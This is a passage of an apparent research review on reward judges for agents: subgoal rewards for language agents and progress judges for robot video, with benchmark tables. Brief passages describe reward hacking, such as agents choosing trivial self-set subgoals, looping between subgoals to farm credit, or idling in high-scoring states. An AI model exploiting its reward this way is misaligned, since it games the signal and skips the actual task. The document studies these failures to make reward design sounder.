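CALM, the 2024 system for key-and-door rooms, tested the judge more directly. Pignatelli and colleagues collected 256 single transitions from an agent that moved at random, balanced so that about a third showed the agent picking up the key, a third unlocking the door and a third doing neither. They then used seven openly available language models to classify whether each transition achieved a subgoal. The researchers supplied the two subgoals in one condition and had each model generate its own in the other.

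Precision is the share of reported achievements that were real, recall is the share of real achievements that the model reported, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The table shows the best model in each condition, plus one other result for Llama 3 70B. The last row is a simple calculation for a program that always reports an achievement.

| Judge | Subgoals | View | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
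| Mixtral 8x7B | supplied | whole screen | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | supplied | area near agent | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | supplied | whole screen | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | self-proposed | whole screen | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 70B | self-proposed | area near agent | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Always "yes" | none | none | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

An F1 of 0.83 is only slightly better than the score from answering "yes" every time, though Pignatelli and colleagues considered the results promising. The balanced sample also understates the harm from false alarms. With self-proposed subgoals and the whole screen, Llama 3 70B reported an achievement in 66 of the 85 transitions that had none. On the best route through the corridor, ten of the twelve steps neither pick up the key nor open the door, so at that rate the agent would receive about eight undeserved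 rewards. With supplied subgoals, the model raised only 3 false alarms but missed half of the real achievements.

Some of these false alarms may be reasonable subgoals that the human annotator's list did not include. For example, the models often proposed going to an object. The study only labelled subgoals and trained no agent, so it did not test whether rewards of this quality would help or harm learning. Even a perfect judge of this kind would reward only the end of the detour. The first three steps toward the key achieve no subgoal on the list, so they would earn neither a reward nor a penalty.

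In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) trained agents with a reward function fitted to a language model's choices. The model compared two observations from anywhere in an attempt and chose the one that showed more progress. In a small world with a key, a door and a goal, the reward peaked when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door. An agent trained on this reward reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal.

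In three kinds of task, the learned rewards correlated more strongly with agents' own value estimates from late in training, when the agents were better, than with earlier estimates. For the word game Wordle, the correlation with the values of a nearly optimal policy was almost perfect. The judges' assessments apparently reflected some of what an agent otherwise learns only from experience.

This foresight depended on familiar rules. When the researchers changed the meaning of Wordle's colours, the model's preferences correlated very poorly with the optimal values. In NetHack, instead of using *Motif*'s correction for repeated events, the researchers told the judge to avoid repetitive play. This worked when the judge compared sequences of observations and kept making new comparisons as the agent learned, but performance collapsed when it made all its comparisons in advance. A reward based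 only on the current observation did equally badly, because a single screen doesn't show what the agent has already done.

### Subgoal rewards for language agents

The work of 2026 applies subgoals to agents that are themselves language models, and often takes the job of recognising achievements away from the language model. BEACON, from Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, uses a program that inspects each transition for a visible change, such as a successful pick-up. Each such change is a milestone. BEACON then gives credit to the steps that led to it:

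$$r_t = R\,\gamma^{\,t_k - t}$$

Here $t_k$ is the step that reached the milestone, $R$ is the reward for reaching it, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. The walk to the key gets credit because the agent ended up with the key, so the program doesn't need to measure distance. The rule gives no credit to steps after the last milestone of an attempt.

BEACON next compares each step's reward with the average reward per step among attempts that reached the same milestone. When $R = 1$ and one attempt goes straight to the key while the other visits the door first, the mistaken first step to the right scores −0.19. Unlike under GRPO, the step from cell 4 to cell 3 scores the same in both attempts, −0.03, and picking up the key scores +0.12. The correct first step scores slightly below zero because the rule gives less credit to steps further from the milestone, but it scores much better than the mistake.

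Wang, Yan and colleagues trained a small language model on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). GiGPO, their strongest comparison, looks for moments when different attempts pass through the same state and compares the actions taken there. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Method | ALFWorld, all | ALFWorld, long tasks | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
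|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 21.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 79.5 | 65.0 | 25.8 |
| BEACON | 91.4 | 92.9 | 75.6 | 45.3 |

During GRPO training on ALFWorld, between 39 and 47 percent of attempts reached at least one milestone and then failed. GRPO gave them the same reward as attempts that reached none, whereas BEACON could learn from the part that went well. This helps explain why BEACON's lead over GRPO was largest on long tasks.

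However, the comparison between attempts has the same weakness as recursive optimality. If "leave the room" were a milestone in Dietterich's example, attempts using the nearest door would reach it sooner, and their steps would score higher. The other part of BEACON's signal compares whole attempts only by success or failure, so it wouldn't correct this preference if both routes reached the goal.

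Web pages rarely offer such clear milestones, so Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a larger language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check whether a web agent had reached each subgoal. Their training raised the success rate of Gemma 3 12B, an open model, from 6.4 to 43.0 percent on a set of web tasks. The best earlier open system had reached 38.4 percent. They say a central difficulty is where subgoals come from and how reliable they are. They also give up the strict guarantee of potential-based shaping to get more frequent feedback.

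In *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its own subgoals. After each action, it reflects on whether it has completed the current subgoal, then either continues or writes the next one. Once the agent moves on, the system replaces the detailed history of the old subgoal with a short record.

An agent that earned rewards for completing subgoals of its own choosing could choose trivial ones. HIPIF instead penalises clear errors, which its designers expected to reduce reward hacking. Success on the whole task earns 10 points. The agent loses 0.1 points for each of these errors:

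- a subgoal that mentions no object or place in the current surroundings
- a subgoal that ends with a failed action, in an attempt that otherwise succeeds
- the third occurrence of the same action with the same result under one subgoal
- output in the wrong format.

None of these rules compares the agent's position with the goal, so a necessary detour incurs no penalty. Diao and colleagues tested the contribution of each component with a model of 3 billion parameters. VirtualHome is another set of household tasks, and the figures are again percentages of tasks completed:

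| Version | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete HIPIF | 96.1 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| Without error penalties | 90.3 | 57.9 | 57.0 |
| Without reflection | 87.8 | 53.9 | 49.2 |
| Without subgoals or short records | 73.9 | 46.9 | 43.1 |
| GiGPO | 93.8 | 60.9 | 58.1 |

The penalties added between 5 and 8 percentage points. Removing the subgoals lowered performance by far more, but that version also replaced the short records with an ever-growing history, so the difference doesn't measure the value of subgoals alone. The lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld is about three of the 134 test tasks.

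One failed attempt shows why the agent has to detect when a subgoal is complete. The task was to put two rolls of toilet paper in the toilet. A version without reflection placed the first roll, then moved on to placing the second before it had found one. The complete system detected that the second roll was still missing and kept looking.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) deals with agents that switch subgoals erratically. It builds on HiPER, which estimates separate values for states where the agent is about to choose a new subgoal and states where it is pursuing the current one. Erratic switching can also mislead a judge. In the corridor, an agent could step left under "fetch the key", switch to "reach the goal", step right, switch back, and repeat this forever. Each step would count as progress, even though the agent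 was only moving back and forth between two cells.

In *Skill-Latent Rewards*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026) use a vision-language model to identify the active subgoal at each step and a language model to write a reward formula for that subgoal. In grid worlds with keys and doors, their agents learned faster and more reliably than agents rewarded only at the end, or agents trained with either of two established methods for spreading the final reward over earlier steps.

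### Who supplies the foresight

One objection is that a judge of subgoals is no less short-sighted than a judge of distance. Whoever wrote the list "key, then goal" already knew that the door was locked and that the key would open it. That person did the difficult part of the evaluation, and the judge only checks whether the agent is following the plan.

The objection is right about the corridor, and experiments on another task also suggest that the list of subgoals is a weakness. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studied a planner for a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. The planner succeeded 73.3 percent of the time when its subgoals were taken from later points in recorded attempts. The paper concluded that the full system's main problem was the quality of the subgoals it generated, more than its ability to carry them out.

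Prompting a model to write subgoals can make it perform worse. Diao and colleagues compared ordinary prompting on ALFWorld with HiAgent, a method that adds subgoals and summaries without further training. With HiAgent, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 48.0 to 42.7 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 60.3 to 47.3 percent. The summaries may have caused part of the drop, but adding subgoals without training clearly did not solve the problem. A small model trained with the same method reached 85.9 percent, compared with 73.4 percent for the same training without it.

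Moving the judgement can still make it easier. Whoever writes the list for the corridor has to know that the key opens the door, but not the value of each cell or the best move from it. Language models seem to have more of the first kind of knowledge. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues found that their models were poor at recognising which observation would follow an action, or which action had led from one observation to the next, but the same models gave preferences that made useful rewards.

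A list of subgoals is also easier to check than thousands of separate verdicts. Someone can read "door, key, goal" and ask why the door comes before the key. They can also train a separate agent on each candidate list and compare the agents' returns, but this requires a reliable measure of the final outcome and can only identify the best of the lists tried.

The designer can also limit the harm from a bad list by treating it as advice instead of requiring the agent to complete every item in order. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a language model writes the subgoals and scores the agent's progress toward each one. The scores reach the agent only through potential-based shaping, with the active subgoal included in the state, so wrong scores don't change which policies are best. With "door, key, goal" as advice, the agent may waste time at the door early in training,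 but the 12-step route is still better.

Some lists of subgoals cannot be complete at the start. If the agent doesn't know that the door is locked, going to the door may be a sensible first subgoal, and "fetch the key" belongs on the list only after the agent tries the handle. The author then has to revise the list during the attempt, and the judge has to tell whether a change of plan follows from new information or merely makes the last step look good.

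## Evidence from judges of robot video

A robot arm that has gripped a cup badly has to let go, back away and try again. The retreat is like the walk to the key, because it moves the gripper away from the cup but the task can't continue without it. Robot videos provide the most direct measurements of how judges treat such movements, since people can study a recording and mark when the task advanced and when it fell back.

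### What anchors the score

A judge that reports progress needs an anchor, a reference that defines what "halfway" means. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods for judging robots and describes how the anchor affects the judgment when a robot backs away to regrasp. A judge that measures how closely the scene resembles the goal can count the retreat as a loss. A judge that learned from the timing of successful demonstrations, where later frames have higher labels, can count it as progress whether or not it helps. A judge that first lists the steps of the task can credit the retreat if those steps include it.

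Suppose another robot has a good grip on the cup and lets go for no reason. If each judge behaves as its anchor suggests, the verdicts are:

| Anchor | Retreat from a bad grip | Retreat from a good grip |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness to the goal | loss | loss |
| Time in demonstrations | gain | gain |
| Procedure that allows a second try | gain | loss |
| Procedure without a second try | loss | loss |

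Only the procedure that allows a second try distinguishes the necessary retreat from the mistake, and only if the judge can see whether the grip is good.

ProcVLM, one of the models in the survey, works this way. It lists the remaining actions and then gives a percentage, which rises as the list gets shorter, much like $V^*$ in the corridor. A failed grip should lengthen the list and lower the score, and the retreat should shorten the list again. But Liang and colleagues warn that a wrong list produces a smooth score for the wrong procedure, as the list "door, goal" would in the corridor.

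A demonstration can also be the anchor. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains a small vision-language model to find the demonstrated step closest to the current picture and then estimate whether the picture comes before or after it. If the demonstration includes a detour, the model can count the detour as progress. However, one picture may fit two steps. In the paper's example, a robot handles the lid of a pot in step 1, before taking out the pumpkin, and again in step 4, after taking it out. Cell 4 of the corridor has the same ambiguity, because the agent passes through it once without the key and once with it.

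The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the labelled progress when the demonstrations were pictures, and 0.64 when they were written. Zhang, Qian and colleagues explain that readers must infer from text the changes that pictures show directly. The labels rise steadily between steps, and the researchers acknowledge that progress in their tasks is relatively clear and monotonic, so these results provide little evidence about retreats.

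### A benchmark of real attempts

Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K from 1,117 videos of robots attempting 52 tasks, to test judges on what robots actually do. Up to three cameras filmed each attempt. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally.

The researchers first listed the conditions that earn credit in each task and the rules for losing it. A robot loses credit if an object that has to stay in place falls, but it keeps credit for an action that only has to happen once. Annotators then marked each completion, failed attempt and loss in the recordings, and a program turned these marks into a score over time. In one recording, a robot earns credit for putting books back on a shelf and then knocks the shelf off the table, so the score drops to zero.

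At one frame per second, the score changed in 17,381 transitions. It rose in 90.2 percent of them and fell in the other 1,702. About half of the decreases came at the end of a failed attempt, because the program gives provisional credit during an attempt and withdraws it if the attempt fails. Another 41 percent followed a drop or a failed release. Only 66 decreases, from seven attempts, came from losing something the robot had already achieved.

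The benchmark compares 27 judges, of which 19 are specialised models for robots. Most of the specialised judges report falls far too often. The median one reported a fall on a quarter of the transitions where the task advanced, which amounts to three or four undeserved setbacks in a steady attempt of 15 frames. The rate was 44 percent for TOPReward, which reads its score from the probability a model gives to the task being complete, and 7.6 percent for VLAC-Cut, whose training data included failures and recoveries. (RoboReward had a lower rate still, but only because its score hardly ever changed.)

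Describing the stage first did not prevent these errors. ProcVLM reported a drop in progress on 34 percent of the transitions that advanced the task, and SOLE-R1, which reasons in words before it scores a frame, did so on 31 percent. A written procedure may be the right reference for judging a necessary step backward, but these models don't yet apply it reliably to the video.

Some of the false alarms may come from necessary detours, but the benchmark doesn't count these separately. Its four special sets of videos isolate other problems: movement without the intended effect, a wrong object or destination, an achievement that the robot later loses, and a camera that misses the decisive evidence. The scoring also skips transitions where the label doesn't change. If a robot backs away after a failed grasp and the label changes only during the next attempt, a judge can call the retreat a setback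 without lowering its score.

Other errors come from the camera angle. Of the 26 judges that could score a single view, 24 did worse when the view hid some of the decisive evidence. In 22 videos the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. When Liang and colleagues gave seven general-purpose models two frames at a time from these videos, six still reported progress on 55 to 99 percent of the transitions. None of the judges could answer that it lacked the evidence. More cameras helped GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. On 205 clips with three synchronised views, its F1 for falls rose from 0.348 to 0.514. If the video doesn't show whether the gripper holds anything, a judge can't tell a needed retreat from a wasted one, however many frames it watches.

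### Two frames or the whole recording

Liang and colleagues queried the seven general-purpose models in two ways. In the first, a model saw two frames one second apart, labelled "before" and "after", and had to say whether the task was closer to completion or further from it. In the second, it saw all the frames in order and gave each a score from 0 to 100. The researchers then read the direction of each change from neighbouring scores. The table shows each model's precision and recall for falls:

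| Model | Precision, two frames | Precision, sequence | Recall, two frames | Recall, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.326 | 0.736 | 0.355 | 0.244 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.123 | 0.442 | 0.466 | 0.176 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.200 | 0.679 | 0.212 | 0.129 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.264 | 0.697 | 0.331 | 0.237 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.183 | 0.529 | 0.236 | 0.112 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.145 | 0.322 | 0.464 | 0.075 |
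| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.287 | 0.688 | 0.384 | 0.196 |

All seven models had higher precision and lower recall when they saw the whole sequence instead of two frames. GPT-6.1 Sol caught about 600 of the 1,702 falls from two frames and about 415 from the sequence, while its false alarms dropped from about 1,250 to about 150. This is a large improvement for an agent that has to retreat, because a judge with fewer false alarms is less likely to penalise it for doing so.

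But some of the gain in precision may come from the option to report no change, rather than from the extra frames. A model shown two frames has to choose between better and worse, while a model shown the sequence can give neighbouring frames the same score. The models did this on 16 to 61 percent of the transitions, and the test counts an unchanged score as a miss but not as a false alarm.

Results from one judge, Jev 1.14, support this explanation. The judge returns probabilities over fixed answers, which the researchers turned into a nearly continuous score, so the score stayed the same on only 4.3 percent of the transitions. With the sequence, its precision on falls rose only from 0.138 to 0.183, and its recall also rose.

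Another comparison suggests that context matters too. The GVL method gives a model the frames in shuffled order so that it can't simply score later frames higher. With GVL, Gemini 3.8 Flash also received the whole recording and gave every frame a percentage, but its precision on falls was 0.167, compared with 0.688 when it received the frames in order. The instructions differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of order. A better experiment would offer "no change" as an answer to both queries and vary only the number of frames.

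Seeing the whole recording can also make judges worse at spotting mistakes that look like progress. After a robot put an object in the wrong place, the general-purpose models caught between 4 and 35 percent of the falls in progress from two frames, but at most 6 percent from the full sequence. They recognised drops much more often. A dropped object looks like a setback, but a judge has to check the instruction to see that a neat placement is wrong. Judging a step by its appearance causes both this error and the penalty for a needed retreat.

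### Why agreement with the clock hides the fault

Researchers often evaluate these judges by how well their scores correlate with elapsed time in successful recordings, a measure called value-order correlation. It is easy to apply because it needs no labels beyond the order of the frames. However, using it means assuming that later frames are closer to completion, and the correlation can stay high even when a judge is wrong about a whole stretch of an attempt.

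On the best route through the corridor, for example, the distance score falls on the first four of the twelve steps. Its correlation with time is still 0.72, because it rises on the other eight as the agent moves back toward the goal. On the successful attempt that visits the locked door first, the exact values, $V^*$, have a correlation of 0.98 with time rather than 1, because they fall during the two wasted steps. A judge that ignores the agent and outputs only the elapsed time scores 1, so this measure ranks it above a judge that outputs the exact value of every state.

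Liang and colleagues included such a clock among their controls. It correlated with time more strongly than every judge did, but detected no falls. RoboReward had one of the highest correlations among the specialised judges, 0.807, and the lowest F1 for falls, 0.072. In 52 of the 153 pairs of specialised judges, the judge with the higher correlation was worse at detecting falls.

On the 131 attempts where the true score fell at some point or ended below completion, 17 of the 27 judges also usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. Such a judge would approve both needed and pointless retreats, because it approves almost anything that happens later.

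A judge that evaluates individual steps poorly can still be useful for comparing finished attempts. Of the tenth of attempts that RoboReward scored highest, 93 percent were complete successes, compared with 47 percent of a random selection. In tasks where attempts differed, the attempt with GPT-6.1 Sol's highest final score was the most complete one 85 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent by chance. A developer could use either judge to filter whole attempts, but these results don't justify using their scores to reward or remove individual steps.

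### Labels that fall during errors

Most demonstrations succeed, so a judge trained on them gets few examples of lost progress. Developers can add examples in which the progress label falls, but the label has to fall during the mistake and not during the retreat that repairs it.

*SARM* (2025) estimates the current stage of a task and a continuous progress score for every frame. A necessary detour can therefore count as progress if it has its own stage. *SARM2* (2026), the successor to *SARM*, uses 22 general classes of action instead of stages that people have to annotate for each new task. Knowing the stage or class of action is not enough to tell whether a movement within it is a mistake.

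*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which errors occurred, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Every recording ends in success, and 263 contain a mistake followed by a recovery.

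The label normally rises at a constant rate within a stage. During an error, it falls by

$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right)$$

per frame, where $\alpha$ is its previous rate of increase, $v$ is its value just before the error and $L$ is the number of frames in the error. After the error, it rises in a straight line toward the end of the stage, unless another error interrupts it. Suppose the label is at 0.30 and rising by 0.001 per frame when a 60-frame error begins. It falls to 0.24 and then starts to recover.

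These labels can credit a retreat that repairs a mistake if the annotator marks the error as ending before the retreat begins, but they penalise the retreat if the marked error includes it. Planned detours cause less trouble. For example, the robot has to turn a bottle so that a camera can read its code. This brings the bottle no closer to the storage basket, but the label still rises because scanning is a stage.

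The size of the label's fall has less to do with the task. An empty grasp and a dropped bottle lower the label equally if they have the same starting score, rate and duration, even if the robot takes much longer to recover from dropping the bottle. In the corridor, dropping the key takes one step but lowers the state's value by ten points.

REMORA, the model that Wang, Niu and colleagues trained on these labels, keeps a small visual memory that it updates with each frame. It predicts a probability for each of 201 progress levels instead of a single number. If a frame could belong to an early or a late stage, the probabilities may have two peaks, and the average level would match neither stage. REMORA picks the peak nearest its previous estimate. The score can still fall, but it is less likely to jump between stages that look alike.

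They compared REMORA with SARM, which they trained on the same labels. The error is the average distance from the label on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation measures how well a judge orders the frames by labelled progress:

| Task | Recordings with mistakes | REMORA, error | SARM, error | REMORA, rank correlation | SARM, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 1 of 196 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
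| Bottles | 25 of 120 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.959 | 0.978 |

REMORA's clearest advantage is on parcels, where the test set contains almost no mistakes. On bottles, its error is only slightly lower than SARM's, and SARM orders the frames better. REMORA's scores are much smoother on both tasks. These averages cover whole recordings, most of which contain no mistakes, so they don't measure how well either model separates a mistake from the retreat that follows.

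Choosing a peak did help on bottles, where using the median of the predicted distribution instead gave an error of 0.060 and a rank correlation of 0.870. The evidence for memory is weaker, because Wang, Niu and colleagues compared it with fixed windows only on parcels. In that test, a fixed window of four frames spread over 3 seconds gave an error of 0.0114, compared with 0.0110 for memory. Memory could give a judge a record that the last grip failed, but the parcel test includes hardly any such cases.

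### Comparing before with after

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, train a judge to compare two moments directly. It sees the start, the goal, a "before" state and an "after" state, and it returns a signed number called a hop. To create the labels, people divide expert recordings at key moments, and a program samples an equal number of states from each part and spaces their progress scores evenly from 0 to 1. For states $s_p$ and $s_q$, the hop is

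$$H(s_p,s_q)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\Phi(s_q)-\Phi(s_p)}{1-\Phi(s_p)} & q\ge p\\[2ex]\dfrac{\Phi(s_q)-\Phi(s_p)}{\Phi(s_p)} & q<p\end{cases}$$

The judge thus measures a gain as a share of the progress that remains and a loss as a share of the progress already made. This keeps the reconstructed score between 0 and 1 when the judge adds up many hops. The examples of losses are reversed pairs from the expert recordings.

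In the corridor, this method can label both detours correctly. If the expert takes the best route and the key moment is the pickup of the key, the score rises from 0 to 0.5 on the way to the key and from 0.5 to 1 on the way to the goal. The first move, from cell 4 to cell 3, has a hop of +0.125. The expert later carries the key from cell 3 to cell 4, and reversing that pair gives an example of moving from cell 4 to cell 3 with the key, which has a hop of −0.083. A judge whose input shows the key can learn to tell the two moves apart, but one given only the agent's position gets contradictory labels for the same movement.

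A retreat after a failed grasp is harder to judge, because an expert who grips the cup on the first try never needs to retreat. The closest training example is the expert's approach played in reverse, which shows an empty gripper moving away from the cup and is labelled negative. The judge may therefore penalise a retreat that a less skilled robot needs. Reversed recordings are also poor examples of real accidents, since a falling cup doesn't look like a reversed recording of someone lifting one.

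Tan and colleagues report good results in practice. They adapted the judge to each task with one human demonstration and then trained robots on eight real tasks. The robots reached an average success rate of 95.2 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for a method with rewards only for success. In simulation the difference was small, 81.0 against 79.9 percent. On three of the real tasks, they also removed parts of the method:

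| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 85.0% |
| Only step-by-step hops | 70.0% |
| Only comparison with the start | 65.7% |
| Only comparison with the goal | 62.5% |
| No demonstration of the task | 63.2% |
| Reward $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ without the discount | 41.3% |

The complete version averages three estimates. One adds up the hops between neighbouring states, and the other two compare the current state with the start and the goal, respectively. Tan and colleagues found that, without a demonstration of the task, the judge sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones in unfamiliar situations. They don't say whether any of the good actions were retreats.

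The largest loss came from changing the reward formula. If the agent discounts later rewards but the formula leaves out $\gamma$, the score the agent gains in a state no longer cancels completely when it leaves that state. The total then contains $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted sum of later scores, so the agent is rewarded for staying in a high-scoring state. Robots trained this way reached a good enough state and stayed there, like the agent at the locked door.

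*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) still compares pairs of moments but also shows the judge what happened before and between them. Its training includes failures and recoveries as well as valid progress. This could help the judge connect a retreat with the failed grip that made it necessary. In RRM-Bench-1K, with several camera views, a preview version with 4 billion parameters had a precision of 0.219 and a recall of 0.567 on falls, compared with 0.161 and 0.482 for the original version with 3 billion. The models also differ in size and training, so the added history may not have caused the gain. Nearly four in five of the falls reported by the preview version were still false.

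### Learning from retries

Demonstrators often make mistakes too, and their corrections show where an attempt went wrong. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask annotators to mark only the moment when a correction starts. They train their model, ReTVL, on pairs of moments to give a lower score around the mark than shortly before or after it. The training uses the same logistic formula as the preference models and gives more weight to pairs close to the mark. Outside the periods around corrections, the labels for successful attempts rise with time.

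They tested the model on four tasks with a real robot arm. The table shows how often each judge gave the surrounding moments a higher score than the retry:

| Judge | Correlation with time | Before above retry | After above retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 33% | 92% |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 9% | 83% |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 30% | 85% |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 74% | 97% |

Robometer, a general judge of robot video, gives the scores that correlate most strongly with time, and it almost never lowers its score as the robot drifts into a mistake. ReTVL lowers its score in about three quarters of the comparisons. This test favours ReTVL because it measures a pattern that only ReTVL learned, but Qin and colleagues also tried the more obvious method of using numerical labels that include the falls in score, much as ReSTEP does. That version placed the earlier moment above the retry only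 49 percent of the time. Comparing moments seems to teach the pattern better than assigning each one a number.

ReTVL's scores also helped robots learn from demonstrations. Qin and colleagues cut the demonstrations into short pieces and gave more weight to pieces during which the score rose. Robots that imitated the demonstrations succeeded in 80 percent of trials when ReTVL's scores set the weights, 63 percent when RECAP-Value's scores did, and 41 percent when all pieces had equal weight. Each figure averages four tasks with 20 trials each. ReTVL gave known bad actions an average weight of 0.11, while RECAP-Value gave them 0.54.

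Of the methods here, ReTVL comes closest to separating a retreat from the mistake before it, because it penalises the approach to a bad grip and rewards the correction. But it assumes that every retry follows a mistake, which Qin and colleagues acknowledge may not fit exploratory retries or corrections that fail. If a robot looks in one drawer and then another, marking the second search as a retry teaches the judge to penalise the first, even if the first was the best choice given the information available. A detour that involves no mistake needs no retry mark, so its label rises with time, but the label also rises during wasted time that is left unmarked.

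*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of lost progress. A failed grasp counts as a regression only if the robot was already holding the object, so backing away after closing the gripper on empty air does not count. Renewed movement counts as a recovery only if the robot restores what it lost. Human annotators and a language model labeled these events in real recordings, along with periods when progress stalled. The judge learned from these labels how to rank moments within a recording, while ordinary successful recordings set the overall scale.

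This improved learning in simulated tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for robot arms. The judges' scores reached the robots through potential-based shaping, and every method had the same number of practice steps within each group of tasks. The table shows the percentage of successful trials:

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 36.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 26.8 |
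| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 31.7 |
| Robometer | 34.0 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 40.9 |
| Event2Reward | 46.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 |

On the Goal tasks, robots with Robometer's scores did ten points worse than robots with no progress score. The shaping guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover the speed of learning. Robo-Dopamine's results are harder to compare because it had only one demonstration per task to adapt to, while Event2Reward and Robometer shared a larger set of recordings.

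On four of the LIBERO-10 tasks, Nie and colleagues also compared kinds of training data for the judge. They averaged the success rate over the whole of training, so faster learning raised the score. Labels based on time alone gave 19.6 percent, adding preferences between whole attempts gave 19.4 percent, and adding the rankings within attempts gave 36.7 percent. Even with those rankings, the judge ordered moments correctly only 54 percent of the time on new recordings with a lasting loss of progress, up from 42 percent with time labels alone.

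Event2Reward's rule detects setbacks but doesn't distinguish necessary ones from unnecessary ones. If a robot holds a cup by the wrong side and has to put it down to turn it, letting go ends an established grasp. The rule counts this as a regression followed by a recovery, just as it would if the cup had slipped. Shaping would return the lost score once the robot holds the cup again, but a filter that removes every movement with a falling score would delete the release.

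## Evidence from judges of language agents and written reasoning

A programmer who receives a bug report often starts by writing a test that fails. If all 40 tests passed before, 40 of 41 pass now, so a judge that tracks the pass rate records a loss. Yet the failing test reproduces the bug and will later show whether the repair works. Language agents take many steps like this. They leave code broken while they change a function that other code calls, open a web page only to rule it out, or abandon a line of proof that leads nowhere.

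Few of these steps are strictly necessary. An agent can fix a bug without reproducing it, or happen to open the right page first. Most of the steps are sensible exploration, the best choice given what the agent knows, even if the screen shows no progress. A judge of a language agent has an advantage over a judge of robot video because the transcript usually contains the agent's commands, their results and often its reasons.

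### Trial and error on a screen

Some designers give up this advantage so that one judge can assess any agent. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge, ExeVRM, on about 53,000 recordings. It receives the user's instruction and one screenshot per action, without the agent's reasoning or commands, and predicts whether the attempt succeeded.

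The larger of two versions judged 84.7 percent of 789 test recordings correctly. Song and colleagues report that on long attempts by agents using Ubuntu, a desktop operating system, the model can mistake trial and error for failure even when the agent succeeds. In their example, an agent clicks several neighbouring spreadsheet cells before it hits the right one. They didn't measure how often this happens, but their results by group fit the description. The table shows recall, here the percentage of successful attempts that each judge recognised:

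| Judge | Ubuntu, agents | Ubuntu, people | Mac and Windows | Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExeVRM 8B | 77.7 | 84.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| ExeVRM 4B | 69.1 | 78.0 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before this training | 82.9 | 65.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0 | 71.0 | 76.8 | 71.0 |
| Seed-2.0 Pro | 85.1 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 71.0 |

ExeVRM 8B rejected about 21 of 94 successful attempts by agents. The general-purpose models did better on these attempts than on the other groups, so the attempts aren't simply harder to recognise. Training lowered the 4B model's recall on agents' attempts and raised it on the other three groups, but the 8B model improved on all four.

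One possible explanation is that a model learns from the training data to treat fumbling as a sign of failure. The real failures came from agents on Ubuntu, where 68 percent of the training attempts failed. For the other three groups, the researchers made failures by pairing a successful recording with an instruction it didn't fulfil, so those failures look as tidy as the successes. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the agents' test recordings cover only ten tasks. A direct test would compare successful attempts at the same task with and without false starts.

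A judge that looks only at the last screenshot can't penalise a false start. When Song and colleagues prompted an untrained 8B model with the last screenshot and a list of the actions, it correctly judged 55.0 percent of people's attempts on Ubuntu, compared with 84.0 percent for the trained video judge. Some of that difference comes from the training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the intermediate frames contribute.

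### Confidence that grows with the length of a run

Coding agents can work for a hundred steps or more before anyone tests the result. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether unfinished attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects, would succeed. A language model writes a rubric (a weighted list of criteria) for the task and its current stage, and a judge scores the attempt against it.

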